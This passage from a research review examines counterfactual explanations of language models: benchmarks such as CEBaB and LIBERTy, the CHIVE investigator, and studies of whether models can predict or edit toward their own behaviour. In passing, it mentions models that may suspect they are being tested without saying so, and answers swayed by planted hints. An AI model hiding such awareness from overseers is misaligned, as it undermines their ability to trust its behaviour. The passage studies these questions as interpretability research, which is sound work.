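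They tested this on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which people had edited one concept at a time. For each review, they estimated the effect once with the human edit and once with the generated one, then measured the distance between the two estimates. The errors below are averages over five explained models, three distance measures and 24 kinds of change.

| Source of the changed review | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
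|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random matching | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Matching searches existing reviews for one that has good service and otherwise resembles the original, such as "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." This can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating text. The best matching method used ChatGPT's edits to train a model that recognises suitable matches. Its error fell to 0.09 when the human edits were among the candidates, so it is good at finding a close counterpart when one exists, though usually none does.

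Averaging the effects over ten texts helped every method, presumably because the accidental features of each text partly cancel out. T5 did well, but it was trained on edits from the same project that supplied the reference edits, so it may have learned those annotators' habits as well as how to change a concept.

Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanations, order-faithfulness. An explanation is order-faithful if it ranks one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger effect on the model. They prove that methods which only look at correlations can fail this standard, and that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always meet it if the counterfactuals give the right prediction on average. Counterfactuals don't satisfy that condition if the language model writing them regularly drops mentions of the decor when it makes the description of the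 service more positive.

### When changing one concept changes another

A single phrase can express two concepts. "Person 1 is a gay man" states both an orientation and a gender, and replacing the whole phrase would change both. The editing prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes instructions to write "a gay woman" if the gender should change and "a straight man" if the orientation should. An infiller that blanks out several words at a time cannot follow such a rule.

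Other concepts occur in separate sentences but go together in life. If men and women tend to work in different hospital departments, should an edit that changes a nurse's gender also change the department? Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, settle such questions by inventing the world that the texts describe. They write equations that determine every concept, so they can calculate what would have been different. The department of a nurse, for example, is

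$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

where $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $R$ is a number that stands for race, and $\varepsilon$ is a random term. The result is limited to the range from 0 to 3, where 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry.

One of their nurses, James, is an African American man ($R = 0$) who works in psychiatry. If his random term is 0.8, the formula gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, the value for psychiatry. To create the counterfactual, they change his gender by setting $G$ to 0 and keep the random term. The formula now gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, so the female version of James works in intensive care. GPT-4o writes both versions of the interview from the resulting concepts, using the same template and background facts and no randomness in its choice of words. Toker and colleagues call the second text a structural counterfactual because it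 follows from the equations rather than from someone's judgement about what to edit.

*LIBERTy* contains 3,247 such pairs in three datasets: interviews with nurses, patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has at least eight concepts, compared with four in CEBaB. Human annotators found the intended concepts in 94 percent of cases overall but only 85 percent for the personal statements. They rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for how plausible they were as an original and its counterfactual.

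Toker and colleagues explained five models and scored each method in two ways. The error distance measures how far the estimated effect is from the effect of the structural counterfactual. The order-faithfulness score measures how often the method correctly identifies which of two changes to the same text raises a label's probability more, across all possible labels. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

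| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching by sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a classifier trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

This reverses the result on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models both make small edits to a given text, so a generator can score well on a benchmark of human edits by imitating people. In *LIBERTy*, the right answer depends on the equations, and the texts available for matching all came from them.

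Gemini also lacked information the test required, because its prompt listed which concepts depend on the one it was changing but not how they depend on it. Suppose it makes James a woman and leaves her in psychiatry. Running the explained model on that text isolates its response to gender, yet *LIBERTy* counts any difference from the intensive-care version as an error. The low scores show that language models are bad at estimating the total effect of a change in an unfamiliar world. They are much weaker evidence about whether such models can change one concept and leave the others alone.

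A smaller experiment on the job applicants fits this reading. When Gemini was prompted to keep all other concepts fixed, the error was 0.54 and the order-faithfulness 0.58. When it was prompted to fix only the confounders and guess the knock-on changes to the mediators, both scores were slightly worse, at 0.57 and 0.54. Toker and colleagues still describe the second prompt as the best and use it for their main results.

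The winning matching method also had an advantage because it finds similar texts with a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, and one of the five explained models is a DeBERTa trained on the same task. For that model, matching had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.50 for Gemini's edits. For GPT-4o the errors were much closer, at 0.48 for matching and 0.58 for Gemini's edits, although matching still ranked the effects better.

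Anyone checking a hiring model for discrimination has to choose between the two kinds of counterfactual. For a woman's application, the first is the same application from a man. The second is the application she would have written if she had been a man all her life, perhaps with different education and jobs. A language model can write the first from the application alone, but the second requires a theory of how gender affects careers.

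### Checking an edit for side effects

A generator that sometimes changes too much is still usable if a check catches its mistakes. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, check every edit before keeping it. They generate the edits with the model being explained, but the check would work equally well with a separate model.

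The model first reads a set of texts and lists concepts that distinguish the possible labels. For each text, it records which labels each concept supports. Then, for each concept, it rewrites the text to strengthen or weaken the link between that concept and one label. For example, it changes "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" to "I feel a strong headache since this morning", which removes sensitivity to light as evidence for migraine.

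The model then records the concepts in the new text. The procedure keeps the edit only if the intended concept changed in the intended direction and no more than one or two others changed with it. If an edit fails, the procedure tells the model which condition the edit violated, and the model tries again, up to five times. An accepted text becomes the starting point for further edits, and this continues for 11 rounds. The procedure doesn't require the final label to change, so it doesn't favour edits with large effects, as a search for label flips would.

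In the headache example, the edit removed the light but added that the headache began this morning, which could matter to a diagnosis. The check will miss this addition if the list of concepts doesn't include how long the symptoms have lasted. Another weakness, which Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same model writes the edit and decides what changed. If it misses a side effect when writing the text, it may well miss it again when listing the concepts.

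They use the accepted texts to infer a graph of how the concepts influence each other and the final label. To test the graph, they predict the label from the concepts it identifies as direct causes. For Gemini 2 Flash on the disease descriptions from *LIBERTy*, these predictions were right 67 percent of the time, against an average of 61 percent for other combinations of concepts. The direct causes also beat the average of other combinations for the other models and tasks, though sometimes by only two or three points. This is modest evidence for the graphs and only indirect evidence that the edits are clean.

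### Running experiments on the explained model

In the methods described so far, someone decides in advance which concept or label should change. CHIVE, the system in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), leaves that choice to a language model, which proposes a cause, tests it on the model being explained and uses the result to decide what to try next. CHIVE works in four steps.

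1. The explained model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 percent of the answers to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, and the explained model answers the new version 30 times. Another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer. The investigator runs 5 to 15 such experiments, always with the same question, so that the results are comparable.
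4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and CHIVE discards the weak ones.

One investigation tested Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, on a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to `max - 1` and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` without changing the calculation, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

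Gemma can evidently follow the calculation, but the parameter names cause its error. Further experiments supported this explanation: `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` did not. CELL would have had difficulty finding this explanation because an infiller would have to choose the same new name everywhere a parameter appears, and it fills the gaps without coordinating them.

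Each investigation yields up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out claims with changes in between because chance could decide those labels. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is labelled true. The false claims are also informative because each describes an edit the investigator chose to test.

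Karvonen and colleagues argue that the labels are valid however capable the investigator is, because they come from the explained model's answers and not from the investigator's opinion. This is correct, and it applies to any generator, including T5 or the explained model itself. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the investigator's written explanations to be partly wrong and don't use them as labels.

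A label can still be misleading if the claim describes the edit badly. Prompts are often longer than 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and an investigator can change something by accident when it rewrites one. CHIVE therefore has a model compare the original and edited prompts and describe the difference without seeing the results. This model flags edits that changed several things at once, which removes about a tenth of the claims. Another model then makes the described change again in its own words, and about a tenth of the claims fail because the result is different.

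Making the same change in different words is a good test of whether the concept causes the effect. If both edits have the same effect, the wording is unlikely to be responsible. Some behaviour does depend unpredictably on wording. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits to the prompt.

A thorough investigation costs about $1.90, including $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the judge. The rest goes to the search for unexpected behaviour. A lighter version with ten answers per prompt costs about $0.90, and the researchers ran 28,330 of these for about $26,000. These figures exclude the cost of running the model being explained. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, also produced successful investigations at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

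### Predicting the result without the experiment

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether tools that read a model's internal activity can replace the experiments. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some runs, Opus could use one of three tools on the model being explained. Activation oracles answer questions about the model's internal activity, natural-language autoencoders describe it in words, and sparse autoencoders break it down into labelled features.

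None of the tools improved accuracy, measured as the chance that Opus rates a true claim above a false one. For Gemma, the tools changed it by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder included a causal link between the two for only 0.6 percent of the claims whose edit had an effect.

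Models trained on CHIVE's results became much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, though a different model trained on the same results did just as well. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the explained model can try the edit instead of predicting its effect. Predictions matter mainly for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so.

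### Causes that the investigator never tries

CHIVE can show that an edit has an effect, but the investigator decides which edits to try. If Opus had not proposed the parameter names, it might have attributed the behaviour to the length of the program or the wording of the request. Experiments could have ruled out both explanations, but Opus would still have had to come up with the parameter names itself.

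Karvonen and colleagues think this is rarely a serious problem. They expect that a leading model can almost always guess an approximately correct cause within 10 to 100 tries. As evidence, they took four puzzling behaviours that other researchers had explained with the help of an interpretability tool. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older versions of Opus and asked for their five best guesses. For every behaviour, both models gave the known cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

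Four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. CHIVE also runs at most about 15 experiments per behaviour, so a cause that takes 50 guesses to find would probably go untested. Researchers had already explained all four behaviours, so the sample leaves out the causes that are hardest to think of.

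## Asking the explained model to write its own counterfactual

An outside investigator can only test the causes it thinks of. The explained model might do better, because the same weights produce both the answer and the counterfactual. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, note that a model could in principle access or simulate its own behaviour while it writes a counterfactual. It would then have privileged access, which means it could use information about itself that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. They also introduced the test that later studies of self-generated counterfactuals have adapted.

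### Predict, edit, classify again

In one of their examples, Llama 2 screens applicants for a senior software job. The test has three steps.

1. The model reads a CV and answers whether the candidate is a good fit. It answers no.
2. The model makes a minimal edit to the CV so that it would answer yes. Here it changes a biology degree to a computer science degree.
3. The same model reads the edited CV in a new session, with no record of the first two steps, and answers the original question again.

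If the new answer is yes, the counterfactual is valid. If it is still no, the model has misdescribed its own behaviour.

The third step needs a new session because a chat model that has just been told to turn a no into a yes may answer yes for that reason alone. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured how much this matters in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* They tested seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets covering decisions about people, sentiment, sentence pairs and school arithmetic. They prompted each model to edit a text so that it would produce a specified answer, and counted the edit as valid only if the model then gave exactly that answer. The table shows the percentage of valid edits for their four larger models, first in a new session and then with the earlier conversation still visible.

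| Model | Arithmetic, new / visible | Income, new / visible | Film reviews, new / visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 / 61 | 67 / 99 | 94 / 86 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 / 86 | 53 / 99 | 98 / 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3 / 54 | 34 / 50 | 92 / 54 |

Mistral seems to explain its arithmetic well when the conversation is visible, but none of its edits work in a new session. The conversation contains the target number, and the model apparently repeats it instead of solving the edited problem. A visible conversation can also make edits look less successful than they are in a new session, as with DeepSeek's film reviews, so there is no simple correction for the bias.

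In one of the arithmetic problems, Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. A 70-billion-parameter Llama correctly answers 16. When prompted to revise the problem so that its answer becomes 25, it changes the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer is now 22, but in a new session Llama answers 26.

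Llama therefore made two mistakes. It chose the wrong number, since 3.5 pounds would have given 25, and then answered its own problem incorrectly. The second mistake has little to do with self-knowledge. The prompts asked for only the final answer, so most of the models had to calculate it without writing out any steps, and a model that calculates unreliably will miss the target answer even when its edit is correct.

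The low scores also depend on how strictly one defines success. The edit changed Llama's answer from 16 to 26, so it meets the basic definition of a counterfactual. It fails only because the instruction specified a particular number for the new answer. Almost any change to the quantities in an arithmetic problem would meet the basic definition, so a test that used it would be too easy to be informative.

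### Success depends on the task

Madsen and colleagues tested five models on film reviews, two sets of reading-comprehension questions and a set of sentence pairs. Llama 2 and Mistral produced valid counterfactuals consistently only for the film reviews, and the two Falcon models did badly on all four datasets. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar difference between tasks. Counterfactuals written by Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' own sentiment labels in at least 94 percent of cases, but counterfactuals worked less well on the study's other task.

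Larger models seem to be better at producing valid counterfactuals, though not always. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used the direct prompt and a new session, the larger of two models from the same family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in 5. They nevertheless write that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often, which most of their results contradict.

High validity can come with very large edits. In the single-sentence film reviews, the valid edits changed between 42 and 80 percent of the text on average, depending on the model. Madsen and colleagues give an example with a longer review, which calls a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly awful and complains that it seems to be set in America and that Kelly has an Irish accent. When prompted to reverse the sentiment with as few edits as possible, Llama 2 changed "awful" to "fantastic" and "worst" to "best",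 but it also made the story American, moved the apparent setting to Australia and gave Kelly an Australian accent. The counterfactual passed the test because the label changed to positive, though the accent and setting probably had nothing to do with that change.

### Finding the true minimal edit

Nobody can check every smaller edit of a film review, so these studies could not measure how far the edits were from minimal. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) solved this by using sets of possible inputs small enough to test completely. One dataset combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education to describe 1,920 people, and the explained model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. The other two contain 1,600 houses, for which the model predicts a price above or below $1.5 million, and 1,936 patients, for whom it predicts whether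 they have heart disease.

Once the model has classified every combination, its answers form a lookup table. A self-generated counterfactual is valid if the table shows that it changes the model's answer. The true minimal edit can be found by searching the table for the entry closest to the original input that has the other answer. The model's predictions don't need to be accurate, because the table records what the model answers, not what people really earn.

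Mayne and colleagues measure the distance between two entries $z$ and $z'$ as

$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $\text{range}_k$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of feature $k$. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original minus the distance of the true minimal edit.

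Suppose a model predicts a low income for a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma, and the closest person with a high predicted income is a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree. The bachelor's degree is five steps higher on an education scale with a range of 23, so the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{5}{23} \approx 0.11$. If the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a master's degree, the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{15}{79} + \tfrac{6}{23}\right) \approx 0.23$, an excess of 0.12. The proposal is valid, but it wrongly suggests that age mattered.

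The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each received one kind of prompt that asked for any edit that would change its answer, and another that asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to calculate the distance. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Dataset | Prompt | Valid | Excess distance of valid edits | Exactly minimal |
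|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any edit | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest edit | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any edit | 96% | 0.36 | under 0.1% |
| House prices | Smallest edit | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any edit | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest edit | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

When the models could make any edit that changed their prediction as required, they made huge ones. In 46 percent of the cases where the price had to rise above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This is a valid counterfactual, but it shows only that o3 predicts a high price for an enormous house.

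When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, most of the edits were too small to change the answer. Averaged over all models and datasets, the share of exactly minimal edits rose only from 2.9 to 14.9 percent, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any dataset. The low excess distances in these rows leave out the edits that failed, which makes the results look better than they are. Mayne and colleagues observe that a small edit tends to succeed when the original input is already close to the boundary, where a slight change in the right direction is enough.

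A small edit that doesn't change the model's prediction can do more harm as an explanation than one that does change it but is larger than necessary. A doctor who is told that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed a prediction of heart disease may base treatment on that, even though the model would have predicted heart disease either way.

### Why the small edits miss

If a model's answers near the boundary changed from one run to the next, no edit could reliably land just beyond it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 3.3 70B the income question in 50 different wordings. Its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 percent of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. With three other distance measures, the validity of Llama's counterfactuals still fell from 100 percent to about 12 percent when the prompt asked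 for the smallest edit, so the choice of measure wasn't responsible either.

Difficulty judging which edit was smaller may have held back the models without explicit reasoning. Given one house and four others, they picked the closest in only 58 to 72 percent of trials. But o3 picked the closest in all 1,000 trials and still often failed to find the boundary, since only 40 percent of its small edits to houses were valid.

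The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 70B offers a better clue. Mayne and colleagues read 30 examples and found none in which the model tried to predict its own answers. In one, it reasoned that large houses cost more, so it cut the area from 8,000 to 2,000 square feet and removed two bathrooms and a floor. It treated the task as a question about house prices, although the prompt asked for an edit that would change "your answer".

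They then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose an edit, imagine receiving the edited data in a new session, predict its own answer, adjust the edit accordingly, repeat this for at least five candidates, and choose the closest one it expected to work. The model followed the plan, but many of its predictions about its own answers were wrong. Validity on house prices rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

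The plan resembles the searches described earlier, except that the model guesses the result of each trial. Real results would make the task easy, because the area of a house takes only 20 possible values. If a larger area never lowers the predicted price, repeatedly halving the range finds the value at which the answer changes in at most five runs of the model. Mayne and colleagues' results are therefore a strong reason not to trust an untested minimal edit, but they don't show that the model would be a bad generator in a search that tests its proposals.

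### Larger models flip their own labels more often

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance, but Kalyvas and colleagues found a very strong one. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. The correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The table gives flip rates in percent for seven of the models. In the "direct" columns, the prompt asks only for a minimal edit. In the "guided" columns, the model first lists the words that caused the label and then changes only those.

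| Model | Film reviews, direct | Film reviews, guided | Sentence pairs, direct | Sentence pairs, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3 | 4 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 94 | 65 | 64 |
| Llama 70B | 82 | 89 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17 | 12 | 53 | 55 |
| Qwen 7B | 65 | 81 | 80 | 85 |
| Qwen 32B | 92 | 82 | 95 | 90 |
| Qwen 72B | 94 | 83 | 94 | 92 |

The two findings are compatible. The 12-point gain is an average, and the flip rate rises steeply among the small models and then flattens. With the direct prompt on film reviews, Llama gains 77 points between 1B and 8B but only 2 between 8B and 70B. Mayne and colleagues tested only models with at least 27 billion parameters, a range where the flip rate has little room to grow.

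The studies also set different tasks. Kalyvas and colleagues ask for minimal edits too, but they count any edit that flips the label as a success, even one much larger than necessary. By that standard, nearly all of Mayne and colleagues' models succeed when the prompt allows any edit. A larger model may well be better at rewriting a review without being better at finding the exact area at which it starts to call a house expensive.

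Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether the edits changed the words that people consider important. Annotators had marked the evidence for each label, and the score, which they call evidence-supported modification precision, is

$$\text{ESMP} = \frac{\text{edits inside the marked evidence}}{\text{all edits}}$$

In the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", annotators might mark "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage" as evidence. An edit that ends with "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising" replaces or deletes seven words, five of them marked, so it scores 5/7, or 0.71. An edit that changes only "dull", "predictable" and "failed" scores 1 because all three words are marked.

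ESMP rises with model size (correlation 0.78). For film reviews, the average rises from 0.33 for the smallest Llama to 0.50 for the largest, and from 0.30 to 0.59 for Qwen. So even the largest models make around half their edits outside the evidence that people marked. As with the word rankings in *LIME-LLM*, agreement with people doesn't show that an edit changes what the model relies on.

Kalyvas and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. The guided prompt had the best ESMP in 15 of 20 settings and also stayed closest to the original text in 15. They conclude that it makes explanations look better but flips the label less often. This is true compared with their third prompt, which leaves the first classification visible while the model writes the edit (the final classification still happens in a new session). The guided prompt flipped more labels than the third in only 6 of 20 settings.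 But it flipped more labels than the direct prompt in 11 of 20, and on average the two are almost equal, at 63 and 62 percent. Its clearest losses to the direct prompt were in the three largest Qwen models, where it did worse on both tasks.

### Edits that would flip any classifier

A high flip rate is weak evidence that a model has any information about itself. If someone changes "the worst film I have seen" to "the best film I have seen", almost any competent classifier will change its label from negative to positive. A model can write this edit using general information about how people express approval, without any information about its own weights. A person who has never used the model could write the same edit.

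Madsen and colleagues point out that if a model imitates human judgement well enough both when it classifies and when it edits, its explanations will be consistent with its behaviour even if it has no knowledge of itself. Their experiment fits this explanation. Their prompts for Llama 2 70B referred either to how "you" would classify the text or to how "a human" would, and the wording had little effect on the flip rate. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't mention the model in their editing prompts, and asked for a change that would affect what "the classifier" predicts.

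The same explanation fits the differences between tasks. Flip rates are high for sentiment, where people and models agree on which words matter, and low for small changes to a house, where each model has its own threshold. Flip rates also rise with model size, as one would expect if larger models are simply better at understanding and editing text.

To separate self-knowledge from skill at editing, one has to test another model's edits on the same explained model. Suppose models A and B each edit the same texts, with the same number of attempts and the same limit on the size of the edit. Write $F(A \to B)$ for the share of A's edits that flip B's label. If A's edits flip A more often than B's edits do, A may know something about itself, or it may just be the better editor. Testing both sets of edits on both models removes the second possibility, and the average advantage of writing one's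 own edits is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(A \to A) - F(B \to A) + F(B \to B) - F(A \to B)\big]$$

A model that edits well in general raises one of the positive terms and one of the negative terms, so the effect of its skill cancels out. If a model's labels are easy to flip, that effect cancels out in the same way.

None of the four studies of self-generated counterfactuals discussed in detail so far ran this control. The closest data come from *Truth or Twist?*, which instead tested which models are reliable judges of edited training data. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B each wrote edits with FIZLE's guided prompt and labelled both their own edits and the other's. The flip rates below, in percent, are calculated from the differences the paper reports between each model's flip rate and that of human annotators.

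| Who wrote the edits | News, labelled by 8B | News, labelled by 70B | Film reviews, labelled by 8B | Film reviews, labelled by 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60 | 53 | 70 | 72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 63 | 83 | 86 |

The 70B model's edits flip the 70B model more often than the 8B model's edits do, by 10 points for news and 13 for film reviews. They also flip the 8B model more often than the 8B model's own edits do, so the gap mostly reflects the larger model's better editing rather than privileged access. By the formula above, the advantage of writing one's own edits is only about 1.8 points for news and 0.4 for film reviews.

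These figures are inconclusive. *Truth or Twist?* counts a flip whenever the new label differs from the correct label of the original text, so a text that the model had already mislabelled can count as a success even if the edit changed nothing. The comparison also doesn't control for the size of the edits. And two models from the same family may share many habits, which would make each unusually good at flipping the other's labels.

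*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) studies explanations in ordinary prose rather than edited inputs, and finds that a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better than those of models from other families. The hypothesis of privileged access therefore has some support, although flip rates can't establish it.

Training can raise the flip rate, but the result is open to the same objection. To build training examples, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, masked each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected the model's prediction. They then had the model replace that word with one that suited the second most likely label. For example, "I hate waking up early" became "I love waking up early". After training on 50,000 examples, a 13-billion-parameter model flipped its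 own label with a one-word edit in 60 percent of tweets, up from 30 percent. When it was trained on the correct sentiment labels instead, the rate was 27 percent.

After training, the flip rate rose from 5 to 42 percent for news topics but fell from 24 to 19 percent for sentence pairs. Where the rate rose, the model may have learned which words its own predictions depend on, or a general skill of finding the one word that decides a text's label. Doi and colleagues did not test the trained model's edits on another model or train another model on the same examples.

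The missing control would require no further model runs in Mayne and colleagues' design, because they recorded seven models' answers to every possible input. Anyone with those tables can look up whether GPT-4.1's edit to a house would have changed Llama's answer, as long as both models gave the same answer to the original. The thresholds also vary between models, unlike the sentiment of "worst" and "best". If Llama's small edits crossed its own threshold more often than the other models' thresholds, after the correction for skill and difficulty, that would be much better evidence of self-knowledge than any flip rate on film reviews.

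## Direct comparisons of the explained model with outside models

Researchers who study introspection in language models routinely give the explained model and an outside model the same task and the same evidence, then check which is more accurate. Most studies of self-generated counterfactuals lack this control. In the introspection research, the task is usually to predict or explain an answer, not to write a counterfactual.

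The privileged-access hypothesis in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

Some self-reports are no more accurate than an outside model's estimates. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their own temperature setting. When the prompt called for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence estimated the temperature just as well.

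Such results apply only partly to counterfactuals. Writing an edit without testing it requires thinking of a promising change and predicting its effect, and these studies measure the second ability. Good predictions could save many attempts by filtering out edits that are unlikely to work. In one test by Karvonen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to say whether a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict on a personal dispute. After training on CHIVE's experiments, it recognised 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and wrongly reported a change in 9 percent of the others. If 15 percent of a generator's edits would work, about the best rate that Luss and colleagues found for Llama's untested edits, a filter with these error rates would raise the share of working edits among those it kept to 62 percent.

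Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model without that training, would raise the share to 50 percent. On exam questions with planted hints, it would do better than Qwen, with 57 percent compared to 22 percent.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They also asked whether the model would answer with an even number, and whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked each reply by running the same model on the original prompt in a separate session.

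Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on roughly 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The table shows the trained models' accuracy, in percent, on types of task that were not in the training data.

| Explained model | Llama 70B predicts | GPT-4o predicts |
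|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 49.4 |

The previous section's correction for skill and difficulty can also be applied to accuracy instead of the flip rate. After this correction, models have an average advantage of about 15 points when predicting themselves. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

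Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. In the example, the model would work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then pick out the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. A label like "positive" is short enough to simulate, so a trained model might be able to check a candidate edit this way before proposing it.

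Another experiment makes it less likely that the models had merely memorised facts about themselves. The researchers changed the behaviour of the self-predicting GPT-4o by training it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35 percent of the time and the old behaviour 22 percent.

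Later papers cite the study for opposite findings, and both are right because they refer to different experiments. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites it as support for privileged access, while Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding no privileged access when hints are involved. In the experiments with hints, the models predicted whether something in the conversation would sway them, for instance whether they would change their answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5 percent of the time.

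Taken alone, these two figures could hide a small advantage for Llama, since GPT-4o is the stronger model. But GPT-4o was also stronger in the main experiment, where Llama beat it by 17 points. The negative result is also more relevant to counterfactuals, because whether a challenge would change an answer is much the same question as whether an edit would, and very different from a question about the second letter of a word.

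### Predicting the effect of removing a hint

Li and colleagues came closer to counterfactual explanations. They gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice exam questions with a hint that named one of the four options at random. Then they removed the hint and recorded the new answer, so each pair of prompts amounts to a simple counterfactual. They trained each model as an explainer on both models' results. The explainer saw the question with the hint and had to say whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

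| Explained model | Explainer | Everything right | Whether the answer changes | Answer without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |

The column on whether the answer changes gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed changes and false alarms. The other two columns give percentages. Each model explains itself better than an outside model does on every measure, with an average advantage of 16 points for getting everything right.

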